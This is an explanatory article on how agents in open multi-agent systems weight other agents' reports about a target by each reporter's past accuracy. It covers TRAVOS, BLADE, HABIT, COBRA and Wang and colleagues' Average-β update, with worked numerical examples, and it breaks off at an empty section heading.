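# Weighting Second-Hand Reports by the Reporter's Track Record in Open Multi-Agent Systems

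## Why an agent relies on other agents' reports

Weighting reports by track record is a way to decide how far to believe second-hand information. An agent that wants to know whether a stranger is reliable asks other agents, then gives more weight to answers from those whose earlier answers better matched what happened afterwards. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which independent programs interact, developed the method in the early 2000s with electronic markets, peer-to-peer networks and shared computing grids in mind.

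*A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) defines a system as open when its agents, which may be programs or people, can come from any background and belong to any organisation, and as dynamic when they decide independently and join or leave at will. An agent in such a system often has to buy a service it cannot inspect beforehand. If the population is large, it may never have dealt with the seller.

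The *asking agent* must decide whether to deal with another agent, the *target*, whose reliability is in doubt. A *reporter*, also called a "witness", "adviser" or "opinion source" in the literature, is a peer that tells the asking agent about its own dealings with the target. The same agent can fill each of these roles on different occasions.

The asking agent could ignore reporters and learn only from its own dealings with the target (its *direct experience*). Lying reporters then cannot mislead it, but it learns slowly. Yu and colleagues describe a model that calculates how many dealings an agent needs before it can do without reports. For a margin of error ε and a confidence level θ, the number is −ln((1 − θ)/2) / (2ε²). By this formula, an agent that wants to be 95 per cent sure of a target's success rate to within 0.1 needs 185 dealings. If the target is bad, most of those dealings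 will go badly for the agent.

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, studied networks in which portable devices relay each other's messages without fixed equipment. Banning second-hand reports would end false accusations, but they found that a ban has more drawbacks than letting reports circulate and limiting the damage from false ones.

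### From counts to an estimate

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, start from a deliberately simple model in which a dealing succeeds if the target fulfils its contract and fails otherwise. The success rate is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the asking agent never sees. The agent knows only the number of successes, *m*, and the number of failures, *n*.

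From the counts the agent builds a curve over all the possible success rates. Before any dealing every rate is equally likely, so the curve is flat. Each success multiplies the height of the curve at rate *x* by *x*, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − *x*. After *m* successes and *n* failures the height is therefore proportional to *x*^*m* (1 − *x*)^*n*. Scaled so that the area underneath equals 1, this is the beta distribution with parameters α = *m* + 1 and β = *n* + 1. Its mean, α/(α + β), serves as the estimate of the chance that the next dealing will succeed:

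estimate = (successes + 1) / (all dealings + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the flat starting curve, and they keep small samples from producing extreme estimates. After a single success, the estimate is 2/3, while the plain success ratio would be 1. With no dealings, the estimate is 1/2, so the flat curve gives newcomers a neutral start. *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (Sen, 2010) lists a neutral start as one of three ways to treat newcomers, along with trusting them until they misbehave and distrusting them until they behave well.

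The mean alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One success in two dealings and fifty in a hundred both give 0.50, but the second curve is far narrower. Teacy and colleagues therefore add a measure of confidence, which is the share of the area under the curve that lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, the share is 30 per cent after two dealings and about 96 per cent after a hundred.

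Confidence also determines whether an agent asks reporters or decides alone. It asks only if its confidence falls below a set threshold. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) explain in *TRAVOS*, the journal version of the work, that once an agent has plenty of direct experience, the risk of a misleading report and the burden of communication can outweigh the small gain in accuracy. They also restrict the counts to dealings under similar obligations, because an agent may do one kind of work well and another badly.

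### Pooling reports by adding counts

In this model, a reporter gives the number of successes and failures it has had with the target. The asking agent totals everyone's successes and failures separately, including its own, and puts the two totals into the formula above. The extra 1 and 2 are added only once for the whole pool because there is only one flat prior distribution.

Suppose an asking agent Q is considering giving a job to a target S. Q has dealt with S twice, once successfully and once not. Reporter A truthfully reports 8 successes and 2 failures. Reporter C falsely reports 0 successes and 10 failures, but Q cannot tell from the report itself that it is false.

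| Evidence used | Successes | Failures | Estimate for S | Share of curve within 0.1 of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q alone | 1 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 30% |
| Q and A | 9 | 3 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 59% |
| Q, A and C | 9 | 13 | 10/24 = 0.42 | 68% |

A's report moves the estimate and narrows the curve, as Q hoped. C's report then pulls the estimate below its starting value. More worryingly, the last column shows that Q's confidence rises again. The confidence measure depends on the amount of evidence, not on whether it is honest, so a false report leaves Q both misled and more confident. Nothing limits C to ten invented failures, either. If C had claimed a hundred, the pooled estimate would have been 10/114, or 0.09.

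Adding counts gives more weight to the larger body of evidence, so A's ten dealings outweigh Q's two. Many other models combine direct experience and reports in fixed proportions, and Yu and colleagues found that most of these weight the two equally. Averaging Q's 0.50 with the 0.75 from A's counts alone would give about 0.63, and the weights would stay equal even if Q had dealt with S two hundred times. The survey advises against fixed proportions for most purposes.

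Teacy and colleagues name two conditions under which pooled counts are exactly as good as first-hand evidence, giving the estimate and the confidence that Q would have reached had it conducted every dealing itself:

- **Common behaviour.** The target's success rate is the same whoever it deals with.
- **Truth telling.** The counts that a reporter states are the counts that it observed.

In an open system, Q cannot safely assume that S treats all agents alike or that reporters tell the truth. S may value A's business more than Q's and put more resources into A's jobs, in which case A's figures of 8 and 2 are true but still mislead Q. A reporter that cooperates closely with the target has a motive to overstate the target's record, and a competitor has a motive to understate it.

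Pooling also assumes that the agents judge success alike and that their reports are independent. If A tolerates late delivery and Q does not, A will count some dealings as successes that Q would count as failures. If C had merely repeated A's figures, Q would have counted 17 successes and 5 failures and arrived at 0.75, with as much confidence as 22 dealings would justify, though only 12 took place. Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, guard against this double counting by requiring agents to report only what they observed themselves.

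### Doing a job and reporting on others

Q can't tell from C's lie about S whether C is a good partner. C might deliver every job on time and still lie about a rival, and an agent that does its own work badly might describe others accurately. If Q kept a single score for work and reporting, C's good work could lead Q to trust its false reports.

In *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003) have every device keep two ratings of each other device relevant to it. One covers conduct in the network, such as whether the device passes messages on, and the other covers how honest its reports are likely to be. A device with a bad conduct rating faces isolation, whereas a bad honesty rating only reduces the influence of its reports. They reason that the first witness to any misbehaviour necessarily disagrees with everyone else, so punishing disagreement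 would silence the most useful reports.

Yu and Singh distinguish an acquaintance's *expertise*, its ability to act in a trustworthy manner, from its *sociability*, its ability to refer others to trustworthy agents. They also keep a separate weight for its credibility as a witness. By contrast, EigenTrust, a scheme for file-sharing networks, uses trust in an agent's service as trust in its ratings.

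### Judging reports by the crowd or by outcomes

Q needs a reason to treat A's report and C's differently. One family of methods, called *endogenous*, uses only the reports themselves and treats those that differ greatly from the rest as suspect. These methods need no history, so they work the first time an agent asks, and they do well if false reports are a minority.

The requirement that most reports be honest is a strong one. Suppose three more agents repeat C's claim of 0 successes and 10 failures. Four of the five reports now agree, so a filter that removes outliers removes A's and leaves Q with 1 success and 41 failures, an estimate of 0.05. Teacy and colleagues describe a case in which honest reports are not the majority even without such a campaign. If no agent has ever dealt with the target, honest agents have nothing to report, and the only reports come from agents with a motive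 to lie.

*Exogenous* methods use information from outside the set of reports, such as the reporter's relationship to the target or, in the approach that matters most here, what the asking agent later observes for itself. A's counts alone imply a 0.75 chance that S will succeed at its next job, while C's imply 0.08. If Q now hires S and the job succeeds, the outcome fits A's report far better than C's, however many agents agreed with C. One outcome proves little, since even a bad target sometimes succeeds. Q therefore stores each report with the outcome that followed, and many such pairs, about many targets, make up the reporter's track record.

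The same test also catches an honest reporter whom targets treat differently from Q. Such a reporter looks much like a liar when judged by outcomes, and Teacy and colleagues intend it to lose influence in the same way. This penalizes an honest reporter, but Q wants to know what will happen to Q, and both kinds of report are equally poor guides to that.

However, outcomes accumulate slowly. Q must hear from the same reporter repeatedly and then deal with the targets of those reports, in a system whose members may leave at any time. A crowd-based filter can help while a reporter is new and has no record.

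Buchegger and Le Boudec use a third test, which is how far a report differs from what the receiving device already believes. They argue that a node's true behaviour is unknown and cannot be proved, so no report can be checked against it. But an agent with little experience has little to compare a report with. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to another model of this kind, which requires ample direct experience of the target even though agents ask for reports because they lack that experience.

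### Origins

In *Belief Revision Process Based on Trust* (2001), Barber and Kim proposed that an agent should revise its beliefs according to how reliable each source of information is. They defined trust as confidence in both a source's ability and its intention to deliver correct information, which covers honest error as well as deceit. They assumed that each agent has only a partial view and no access to the global truth. In a follow-up, *Soft Security*, they proposed that an agent could learn a source's reliability either from how much incorrect information it had supplied or from what other agents said about it.

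Barber and Kim also compared direct and second-hand evidence in experiments that did not account for biased reports. Yu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that second-hand evidence gives an accurate picture sooner, while direct evidence is more useful over the long term. This supports asking other agents early and relying on one's own record later, but it leaves open how much of the early advantage remains when reporters lie. In work on belief revision, Hunter and Tadey's *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* also describes a tool in which trust in a source develops with the accuracy of its past reports.

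Yu and Singh's earlier model combined all testimonies on the assumption that every witness was honest. To address this, their 2003 version gives each witness a starting weight of 1, which falls as the difference between its testimony and the observed outcome grows. They expressed testimonies in Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief into a part for, a part against and a part left undecided.

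Teacy and colleagues published their model, TRAVOS, in 2005, with a fuller version in 2006. They acknowledged that Yu and Singh's method also rated sources by later observations, and said that only further experiments could compare the two. They criticized much of the other work in the field for calculating trust from hand-crafted formulas, which gave the desired results but looked somewhat ad hoc. TRAVOS uses a beta distribution to describe the target. To determine how far to believe a reporter, it uses a second beta distribution, built from the outcomes that followed that reporter's similar past reports.

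## Weighing a report by the reporter's past accuracy

In TRAVOS, the asking agent uses a reporter's history to estimate the probability that its current report is close to the truth, then shrinks the report according to that probability before adding it to the pool. Q can do this for A and C because it has a track record for each, built almost entirely from dealings with targets other than S.

### From past outcomes to a probability

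Reports rarely repeat exactly, so Q usually can't look up what happened the last time A claimed 8 successes and 2 failures. Teacy and colleagues therefore group similar reports. They divide the range of success rates, from 0 to 1, into equal intervals, or bins. Their illustration uses five bins, each 0.2 wide. Q places each report in a bin using the success rate estimated from that report's counts alone. A's report gives an estimate of 0.75, so it goes in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8.

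Q then looks up A's past reports in that bin and counts the successes, *s*, and failures, *f*, that followed them. These counts produce a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, just as a target's record does. Here, though, the curve describes how often targets succeed for Q after A has made this kind of report. The probability of accuracy, written ρ, is the share of the area under the curve that lies inside the bin:

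ρ = ∫ *x*^*s* (1 − *x*)^*f* d*x* over the bin, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

Suppose Q saw 7 successes and 3 failures after A's earlier reports in this bin. The curve then has parameters 8 and 4, and 54 per cent of its area lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so ρ is 0.54. If later outcomes follow the same pattern, the curve will narrow inside the bin and ρ will approach 1. ρ will approach 0 if later outcomes contradict A's reports, because the curve will then concentrate outside the bin.

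C's report implies a rate of 0.08, which falls in the lowest bin. After C's earlier reports in that bin, Q's dealings produced 8 successes and 2 failures. Very little of the area under the resulting curve lies below 0.2, so ρ is about 0.00002.

A reporter has a separate weight for each bin. If C lies only when it criticises a rival, its favourable reports fall in the upper bins, where Q judges them by the accuracy of C's past reports in those bins.

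### Shrinking the report

Q next moves the report towards the flat starting curve, which stands for ignorance. That curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289. If *E* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the curve that the report implies, the adjusted values are:

*E*′ = 0.5 + ρ(*E* − 0.5)

σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289)

With ρ at 1 the report stays as it was, and with ρ at 0 it becomes the flat curve. Q then finds the beta distribution that has the adjusted mean and standard deviation:

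α′ = *E*′²(1 − *E*′)/σ′² − *E*′

β′ = *E*′(1 − *E*′)²/σ′² − (1 − *E*′)

Subtracting 1 from each parameter turns the curve back into counts, which are usually fractional. Q adds them to its own counts as if it had made the observations itself.

| Step | Reporter A | Reporter C |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successes and failures | 8 and 2 | 0 and 10 |
| Mean and standard deviation implied | 0.75 and 0.12 | 0.08 and 0.08 |
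| Bin | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Outcomes after similar reports | 7 successes, 3 failures | 8 successes, 2 failures |
| Probability of accuracy, ρ | 0.54 | 0.00002 |
| Adjusted mean and standard deviation | 0.64 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.29 |
| Counts that Q adds | 2.15 and 0.81 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

With Q's own success and failure included, the pool now holds 3.15 successes and 1.81 failures. The estimate for S is 4.15/6.96, or 0.60. It was 0.42 when Q believed both reporters in full and 0.71 when Q believed only A. The share of the area under the curve within 0.1 of the estimate is 40 per cent, down from 68 per cent when Q counted every report in full, so C's invented failures no longer add to Q's confidence.

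Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, works through a case in which the adjustment changes a decision. An agent assembling a multimedia service needs a supplier of web content. Its preferred supplier has succeeded in all three of their dealings, but three are too few to decide on, so the agent asks three reporters. The first reports 15 successes and 46 failures, the second 4 and 1, and the third 3 and 0. Unknown to the agent, the first reporter competes with the supplier. Adding up the raw reports gives an estimate of 0.32, which would lead the agent to choose another supplier that it rates at 0.61.

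The competitor's record shows that its report is unreliable. The agent had received similar reports from it before 15 earlier dealings, and 11 of those dealings succeeded. The competitor's ρ is therefore 0.0049, and its 61 claimed dealings are reduced to about 0.02. The other two reporters have ρ values of 0.78 and 0.74. After the adjustment, the reports give 0.74, and the agent keeps its preferred supplier.

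### Why claiming thousands of dealings gains little

Teacy considers exaggerated sample sizes perhaps the most damaging result of a reporter's conflicting interests. Multiplying the counts by ρ would not solve the problem. If A, whose ρ is 0.54, claimed 7,500 successes and 2,500 failures, multiplication would still leave more than 5,400 dealings, enough to outweigh everything else Q knows.

TRAVOS limits the claim through the standard deviation. Ten thousand dealings imply a very narrow curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.004. However narrow the claimed curve is, though, the adjusted value can't fall below (1 − ρ) × 0.289, which is 0.132 for A. A curve that wide represents only about ten dealings, and A's inflated claim comes out as 6.5 successes and 3.3 failures. As the number claimed grows without limit, the number of dealings it counts for approaches

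12*E*′(1 − *E*′)/(1 − ρ)² − 3

which is 10.3 in A's case. The limit rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. For a report with the same mean, it is 236 dealings when ρ is 0.9 and more than 22,000 when ρ is 0.99. A reporter with a nearly perfect record can therefore still exaggerate to great effect.

Adjusting the mean addresses a different problem. If Q had no other evidence, even a single weak report would determine its estimate. Moving the report's mean towards 0.5 prevents Q from fully accepting an unreliable report just because it is the only evidence available.

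### Bins and short records

The bin width determines how far off a report can be and still count as accurate. Wider bins give more reporters a ρ close to 1, including some whose reports are only roughly right. Narrower bins require more precise reports and leave Q with fewer past outcomes in each bin. If Q used ten bins instead of five, A's report would fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. Even if all ten earlier outcomes still applied, ρ would be 0.27 instead of 0.54.

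The placement of the bin edges also affects how much influence a report has. In Teacy's example, the reporter claims 3 successes in 3 dealings, which implies a rate of exactly 0.80. Teacy places the report in the bin below that edge, where 18 successes and 8 failures give a ρ of 0.74. If the reporter had claimed 4 successes in 4 dealings, the implied rate would have been 0.83, and the report would have lost most of its influence. It would have fallen in the top bin, where the record of 5 successes and 3 failures gives a ρ of only 0.09.

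A reporter with no record in the relevant bin still gets a weight. The curve for its past outcomes is flat, so ρ equals the bin's width, which is 0.2 with five bins. Teacy and colleagues describe this as an initially conservative belief in reporters. The table shows how slowly A's influence would grow from that starting weight, even if 70 per cent of the dealings after its reports succeeded, a rate an honest reporter in this bin might expect.

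| Outcomes on record in the bin | ρ | Number of dealings that A's ten count for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 7 successes, 3 failures | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| 14 successes, 6 failures | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| 70 successes, 30 failures | 0.97 | 9.2 |

A single unknown reporter has little starting weight, but reports from many of them add up. If twenty unknown reporters each claimed 0 successes and 10 failures, Q would count each claim as about 0.25 successes and 0.75 failures. Together, the claims would lower an estimate from 0.50 to 0.27.

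One way to make up for a short record is to use brokers, which Teacy proposes should add up the counts of all the agents in an organisation. Q can build one record for a broker faster than separate records for its members, but it then can't tell the reliable members from the rest. Q also shouldn't ask both a member and its broker about the same target, because that would count the member's dealings twice.

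Venanzi, Teacy and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Modelling of Community-Based Multidimensional Trust in Participatory Sensing under Data Sparsity*, object that existing methods need many reports from each user to model that user's reliability. They use communities of users to reduce the data required. Zhang and Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Trust Modeling in Multiagent Electronic Marketplaces with Buying Advisors*, combine a buyer's personal knowledge of an adviser with public knowledge and adjust their relative weight over time.

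### The simulated market

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 reporters and 101 targets, one at each success rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. An asking agent estimated each target's success rate, and the researchers averaged the absolute errors. As a benchmark they used an agent that always guessed 0.5, whose average error in this market is about 0.25.

Accurate reporters passed on their counts unchanged. Noisy reporters added random error to the success rate implied by their counts, and lying reporters reversed that rate, so that 0.9 became 0.1. The researchers compared groups in which all, half or none of the reporters were accurate, and averaged each group's results over 50 independent runs.

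When the asking agent had to rely on reports alone, its errors fell as it gained experience with each reporter. It did better than a constant guess of 0.5 when half the reporters lied, but worse when all of them did, although it became more sceptical with experience. The starting weight partly explains this failure, because twenty small misleading contributions can outweigh an empty record. TRAVOS did at least as well as the Beta Reputation System, its closest rival, in every group that contained liars.

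In a further experiment, the researchers compared an agent that used only its own dealings with targets, one that used only reports, and one that used both. They varied the agent's dealings with each target from 0 to 20 but fixed its past dealings with each reporter at 10.

When half the reporters lied, the agent that used both kinds of evidence did worse for a time than the one that ignored reports, because ten past dealings per reporter were too few for it to discount the lies completely. With 20 dealings per reporter, it no longer did worse.

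Ten outcomes were probably too few because, spread evenly over five bins, they leave only two in each. If the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds one success and one failure, ρ is 0.25 whether the reporter is honest or lying, which is slightly more than a newcomer gets. A liar in this market who reports 0.7 about targets that actually succeed 30 per cent of the time will produce that record fairly often.

The market was also easier than an open system in some respects, because reporters kept to one type of behaviour, targets had fixed success rates, and the asking agent kept meeting the same reporters. The figure of 20 therefore shows that a modest record can be enough under these conditions, but a designer couldn't assume the same threshold for another system.

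### Reinterpreting a consistent liar

TRAVOS measures how far a report is from what Q later sees, whatever the cause of the difference. Teacy gives the example of a video supplier that serves the asking agent and a reporter over networks of different quality. The reporter honestly describes better service than the asking agent will get. If the reporter's reports imply a success rate of 0.75 and Q then has 5 successes and 5 failures, ρ falls to 0.23. After 50 successes and 50 failures, it is about 0.02.

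Yet the reporter knows something useful, because both agents will notice if the supplier's servers keep going down, whatever their networks are like. A liar can also be informative. In Teacy's example, Bob says that Alice gave him an orange every time she gives him an apple. Anyone who knows this habit can infer from Bob's report of an orange that he received an apple, but TRAVOS would ignore him. C's record in the worked example is similar, since targets succeeded 8 times in 10 after its very unfavourable reports.

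Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, developed the BLADE model to recover this information. A buyer learns each adviser's *evaluation function*, which gives the probability of each rating for each kind of service, instead of a single accuracy figure. The buyer learns this function by comparing the adviser's ratings with its own experience of the same sellers.

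In their example, a buyer has dealt with one seller ten times and received the goods on time nine times. An adviser rates that seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer concludes that this adviser tends to say "unsatisfied" about punctual sellers. When the adviser then gives an unknown seller nine "satisfied" ratings and one "unsatisfied", the buyer infers that the seller is usually late. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the adviser is lying or rating sellers on something else, such as the condition of the goods.

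The inference follows Bayes' rule. Suppose an adviser says "satisfied" after 20 per cent of punctual deliveries and 80 per cent of late ones, and the buyer starts with even odds. One "satisfied" report then lowers the probability of a punctual delivery to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.2. If the adviser says "satisfied" half the time whether deliveries are punctual or late, the probability stays at 0.5. Random ratings therefore don't change BLADE's estimate, and it needs no separate step to discount them.

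Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with TRAVOS and the Beta Reputation System in a market with 20 advisers, 11 sellers known to the buyer and 11 unknown ones. Deceptive advisers reported the opposite of what they had seen. As the share of deceptive advisers rose from none to all, the other two models' errors grew but BLADE's did not change. When advisers' reports had random noise instead, BLADE performed about as well as the others, since there is little to reinterpret in noisy reports.

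A lie that always reverses the truth is the easiest kind to decode, so the test with deceptive advisers shows BLADE at its best. An adviser could instead rate every seller consistently except one it colludes with. Regan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and expect the ratings of many other advisers to dilute its effect. This protects the buyer less when the buyer has few other advisers.

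*An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (Teacy, Luck and colleagues, 2012) introduced HABIT, which also learns what a reporter's statements mean. The paper makes two objections to methods such as TRAVOS. First, an accurate report is hard to define, because a report based on a few dealings can't be as precise as one based on many, yet in TRAVOS both affect the reporter's record equally if they fall in the same bin. Second, a reporter who always gives one mark more than the asking agent would may lose all influence, although subtracting one mark would make its reports useful.

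HABIT's lower level uses a statistical model for each pair of target and agent to describe how the target behaves towards that agent. Its upper level describes how these patterns vary together across targets. If C's figures are low wherever Q's own are high, the upper level captures the relationship, and Q can use it to interpret C's report about S. The same method can correct for a constant difference in marks or translate between rating scales. Reports based on little evidence automatically have less influence because their probability curves are flatter.

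The upper level also gives Q a starting estimate for a target that nobody has dealt with, based on how similar agents behave. In the researchers' experiments, HABIT predicted an agent's gain from a dealing up to twice as accurately as BLADE.

The extra modelling can take a lot of computation. In *COBRA*, Zeynalvand, Luo and Zhang (2020) tested HABIT on records of 142 users calling 4,532 web services, counting a response within one second as a success. They used 800,000 of about 30 million records, partly because the version of HABIT they chose needed so much time and memory. Reporters in their own system, COBRA, share small predictive models instead of counts. The asking agent trains a neural network on its own outcomes to combine the models' predictions. Most versions of COBRA were more accurate than HABIT on these data.

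Zeynalvand and colleagues also simulated 51 malicious agents and 49 legitimate ones. The malicious agents turned every probability *p* into 1 − *p*. COBRA reached at least 85 per cent accuracy in 90 of 100 simulated settings. As in the BLADE test, the liars were consistent. Reinterpreting a consistent liar's reports makes them useful, but it is riskier than ignoring them if the liar changes its habits. When C unexpectedly tells the truth about S, a buyer that has learned to reverse C's reports will draw the wrong conclusion, whereas TRAVOS gives the report almost no weight.

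### How much weight direct experience gets

TRAVOS needs no separate setting to balance Q's own dealings against those that others report. It adds Q's own counts to the pool in full and shrinks reported counts before adding them. In the worked example, A's report counts as about 3 dealings and Q has 2 of its own, so the report supplies 60 per cent of the evidence. Once Q has dealt with S twenty times, the same report would supply 13 per cent.

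Favouring direct evidence can slightly reduce accuracy when reporters are good. In the simulated market, the agent that used both kinds of evidence was sometimes slightly less accurate than the agent that used reports alone. Teacy and colleagues attribute this to TRAVOS's greater reliance on direct experience. The difference was significant only on the less conservative of their two statistical tests.

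The confidence threshold also affects the balance, because an agent that is already confident enough about a target doesn't consult reporters. In Teacy's multimedia example, the agent requires a 95 per cent chance that its estimate is within 0.2 of the true rate. A supplier with 17 successes and 5 failures passes at 98 per cent. The preferred supplier of web content, with 3 successes and no failures, reaches only 87 per cent, so the agent consults reporters about it.

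An agent can also learn the balance from its results. According to Zeynalvand and colleagues, Fullam and Barber's *Dynamically Learning Sources of Trust Information* (2007) uses Q-learning to set how much second-hand evidence influences the final score. In Q-learning (the name is unrelated to agent Q), a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that bring the best rewards. An agent using it could come to rely more on reports where they have led to good results and more on its own record where they have not. This weight applies to second-hand evidence as a whole, so the agent still needs a track record for each reporter to tell A from C.

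## Updating a reporter's score after each outcome

TRAVOS stores the outcomes that followed each kind of report and recalculates a reporter's weight from them when needed. An agent can instead keep a running score for each reporter and revise it after each outcome. An additive update gives the reporter a good mark for an accurate report and a bad mark for an inaccurate one, and the score is the share of marks that are good. A multiplicative update starts every reporter at the same weight and multiplies that weight by a factor below 1 after each error.

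### Dividing a mark between good and bad

A report about a success rate is rarely exactly right or completely wrong. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, therefore divide the mark for each checked report. The reporter receives a fraction *q* of a good mark and 1 − *q* of a bad one, where

*q* = 1 − √((*p* − *E*)² + σ²)

They call this measure Average-β. Here *p* is the success rate that the asking agent observed, while *E* and σ are again the mean and standard deviation of the beta distribution that the report implies. For a report of *r* successes and *s* failures, the variance is

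σ² = (*r* + 1)(*s* + 1) / ((*r* + *s* + 2)²(*r* + *s* + 3))

The first term under the root is larger when the report is further from the observed rate, and the second is larger when the report is based on less evidence. Their sum is the average squared distance between *p* and the possible rates implied by the report.

Suppose Q hires S and finds it good in 16 of 20 dealings, so *p* is 0.80. A's report of 8 successes and 2 failures has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0144, so its *q* is 1 − √(0.0025 + 0.0144), or 0.87. C's report of 0 successes and 10 failures has a mean of 0.08 and a variance of 0.0059, so its *q* is 1 − √(0.5136 + 0.0059), or 0.28.

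Q then scales the mark by two certainties, *c* for its own observations and *c*′ for the report. Wang and colleagues measure certainty as the area under a beta curve that lies above the flat starting curve, which has a height of 1 everywhere. Certainty is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. One reported failure has a certainty of 0.25, and ten have a certainty of 0.72. Mixed results are less certain than uniform ones, so A's 8 and 2 have a certainty of 0.52.

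The update is

new good marks = (1 − β) × old good marks + *c* *c*′ *q*

new bad marks = (1 − β) × old bad marks + *c* *c*′ (1 − *q*)

where β is the discount factor, the share of old marks that Q forgets at each update. A new reporter starts with one good mark and one bad one. If Q forgets nothing, the first update looks like this:

| Step | Reporter A | Reporter C |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.87 | 0.28 |
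| Certainty of the report | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Certainty of Q's 16 and 4 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Good mark added | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Bad mark added | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Score, from a start of 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The scaling penalises a confident lie more than a tentative one. If C had claimed a single failure instead of ten, it would have received 0.08 of a bad mark instead of 0.32. The scaling also protects reporters from hasty judgements, since an observation based on one or two dealings changes their scores very little.

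However, even a flat lie receives some credit. C's report on S was about as wrong as it could be, yet it still received more than a quarter of a good mark, because *q* measures distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and a report about a target with a rate of 0.80 can miss by at most 0.80. If the target succeeds half the time, the worst possible report receives half a good mark. If C kept repeating its lie, its score would approach 0.28, whereas TRAVOS gives C almost no weight.

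Q multiplies the reporter's score by the certainty of the reporter's record to decide how much of the report to believe, and treats the rest as undecided. A persistent liar with a long record therefore keeps some influence, and a group of them could keep a lot.

### The measures that Wang and colleagues rejected

Wang and colleagues compared Average-β with three other ways of calculating *q*. In these, the report's prediction is its plain success ratio, *p*′.

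- **Linear** takes 1 − |*p* − *p*′|.
- **Max-Certainty** uses the curve from the asking agent's own observations and divides its height at *p*′ by its height at the peak.
- **Sensitivity** uses the curve from the report and divides its height at *p* by its height at the peak.

Their numerical examples all have an observed rate of 0.50 and a reported rate of 0.55. Only the amounts of evidence differ.

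| Dealings observed | Dealings reported | Linear | Max-Certainty | Sensitivity | Average-β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The report is off by only 0.05 in every row, yet Max-Certainty gives it 0.13 once the asking agent has 400 dealings. By then the agent's curve is so narrow that at 0.55 it is far below its peak. Sensitivity has the same problem when the reporter has plenty of evidence, so it gives well-informed reporters low scores for small errors. Wang and colleagues prove that under either measure, *q* can fall to 0 as one of these two kinds of evidence grows, however small the difference between the rates. They find a similar weakness in TRAVOS. Under Average-β, *q* approaches 1 minus the difference as the reported evidence grows.

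Wang and colleagues object that the linear measure ignores how much the reporter knew. A reporter that has hardly dealt with a target might report even odds, and later report 90 successes and 10 failures. If the true rate is 0.9, the second report should get more weight than the first. But the certainty factor in the update already gives it more weight, whichever measure is used to calculate *q*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it is why the measures' average prediction errors did not differ significantly in their simulations.

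They also fault Max-Certainty for rewarding exaggeration. In their example, the asking agent has seen 2 successes and 1 failure, and a reporter claims 1,000 of each. Max-Certainty gives that report 0.79 of a good mark and 0.15 of a bad one, although such a claim could outweigh many honest reports. Sensitivity gives it 0.01 of a good mark and 0.93 of a bad one, which they consider the right response.

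Average-β has the same fault as Max-Certainty here. In this example, a claim of 5 successes and 5 failures would get a *q* of 0.78, while the claim of 1,000 and 1,000 gets 0.83. Claiming more dealings shrinks σ, which usually raises *q*. It also raises the certainty that multiplies the mark. A reporter therefore gains by overstating the number of dealings whenever the reported rate is roughly right, and loses only when the rate is badly wrong.

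### How quickly old marks fade

Without discounting, a new outcome barely changes the score of a reporter with a long record. Discounting limits the total number of marks a reporter can have. If Q forgets 20 per cent of the total at each update, that limit is five, even if every report adds a full mark. New outcomes can then change the score quickly, but Q can never be very sure of it.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation between language-model agents, each agent scores the others' conduct with beta counts that fade after every round. The counts can never total more than ten observations, so trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

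Designers must also decide what happens while a reporter is silent. In that study, the counts fade even after a round with no new evidence, but the flat starting curve does not, so the score drifts back towards one half. A record of 9 good marks and 1 bad gives a score of 0.83, which would fall to 0.75 after ten silent rounds at 10 per cent forgetting. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, applies the decay to the parameters of the beta distribution. If both parameters shrink in proportion, the score stays at 0.83 and only the amount of evidence behind it falls. New outcomes then move the score more easily, but a reporter that was excellent years ago still has a high score when it returns.

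A fixed discount factor suits only some histories. Fast forgetting tracks agents that change, while slow forgetting gives steadier estimates of agents that don't. Wang and colleagues propose *trust in history* to avoid choosing between the two. The asking agent treats its own past record of a target as though it were another reporter and checks it against the target's latest behaviour. It keeps more of the old record when the two agree than when they differ. They apply this method to the records of targets, but their update for reporters still needs a hand-set value of β.

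### Tests of the additive update

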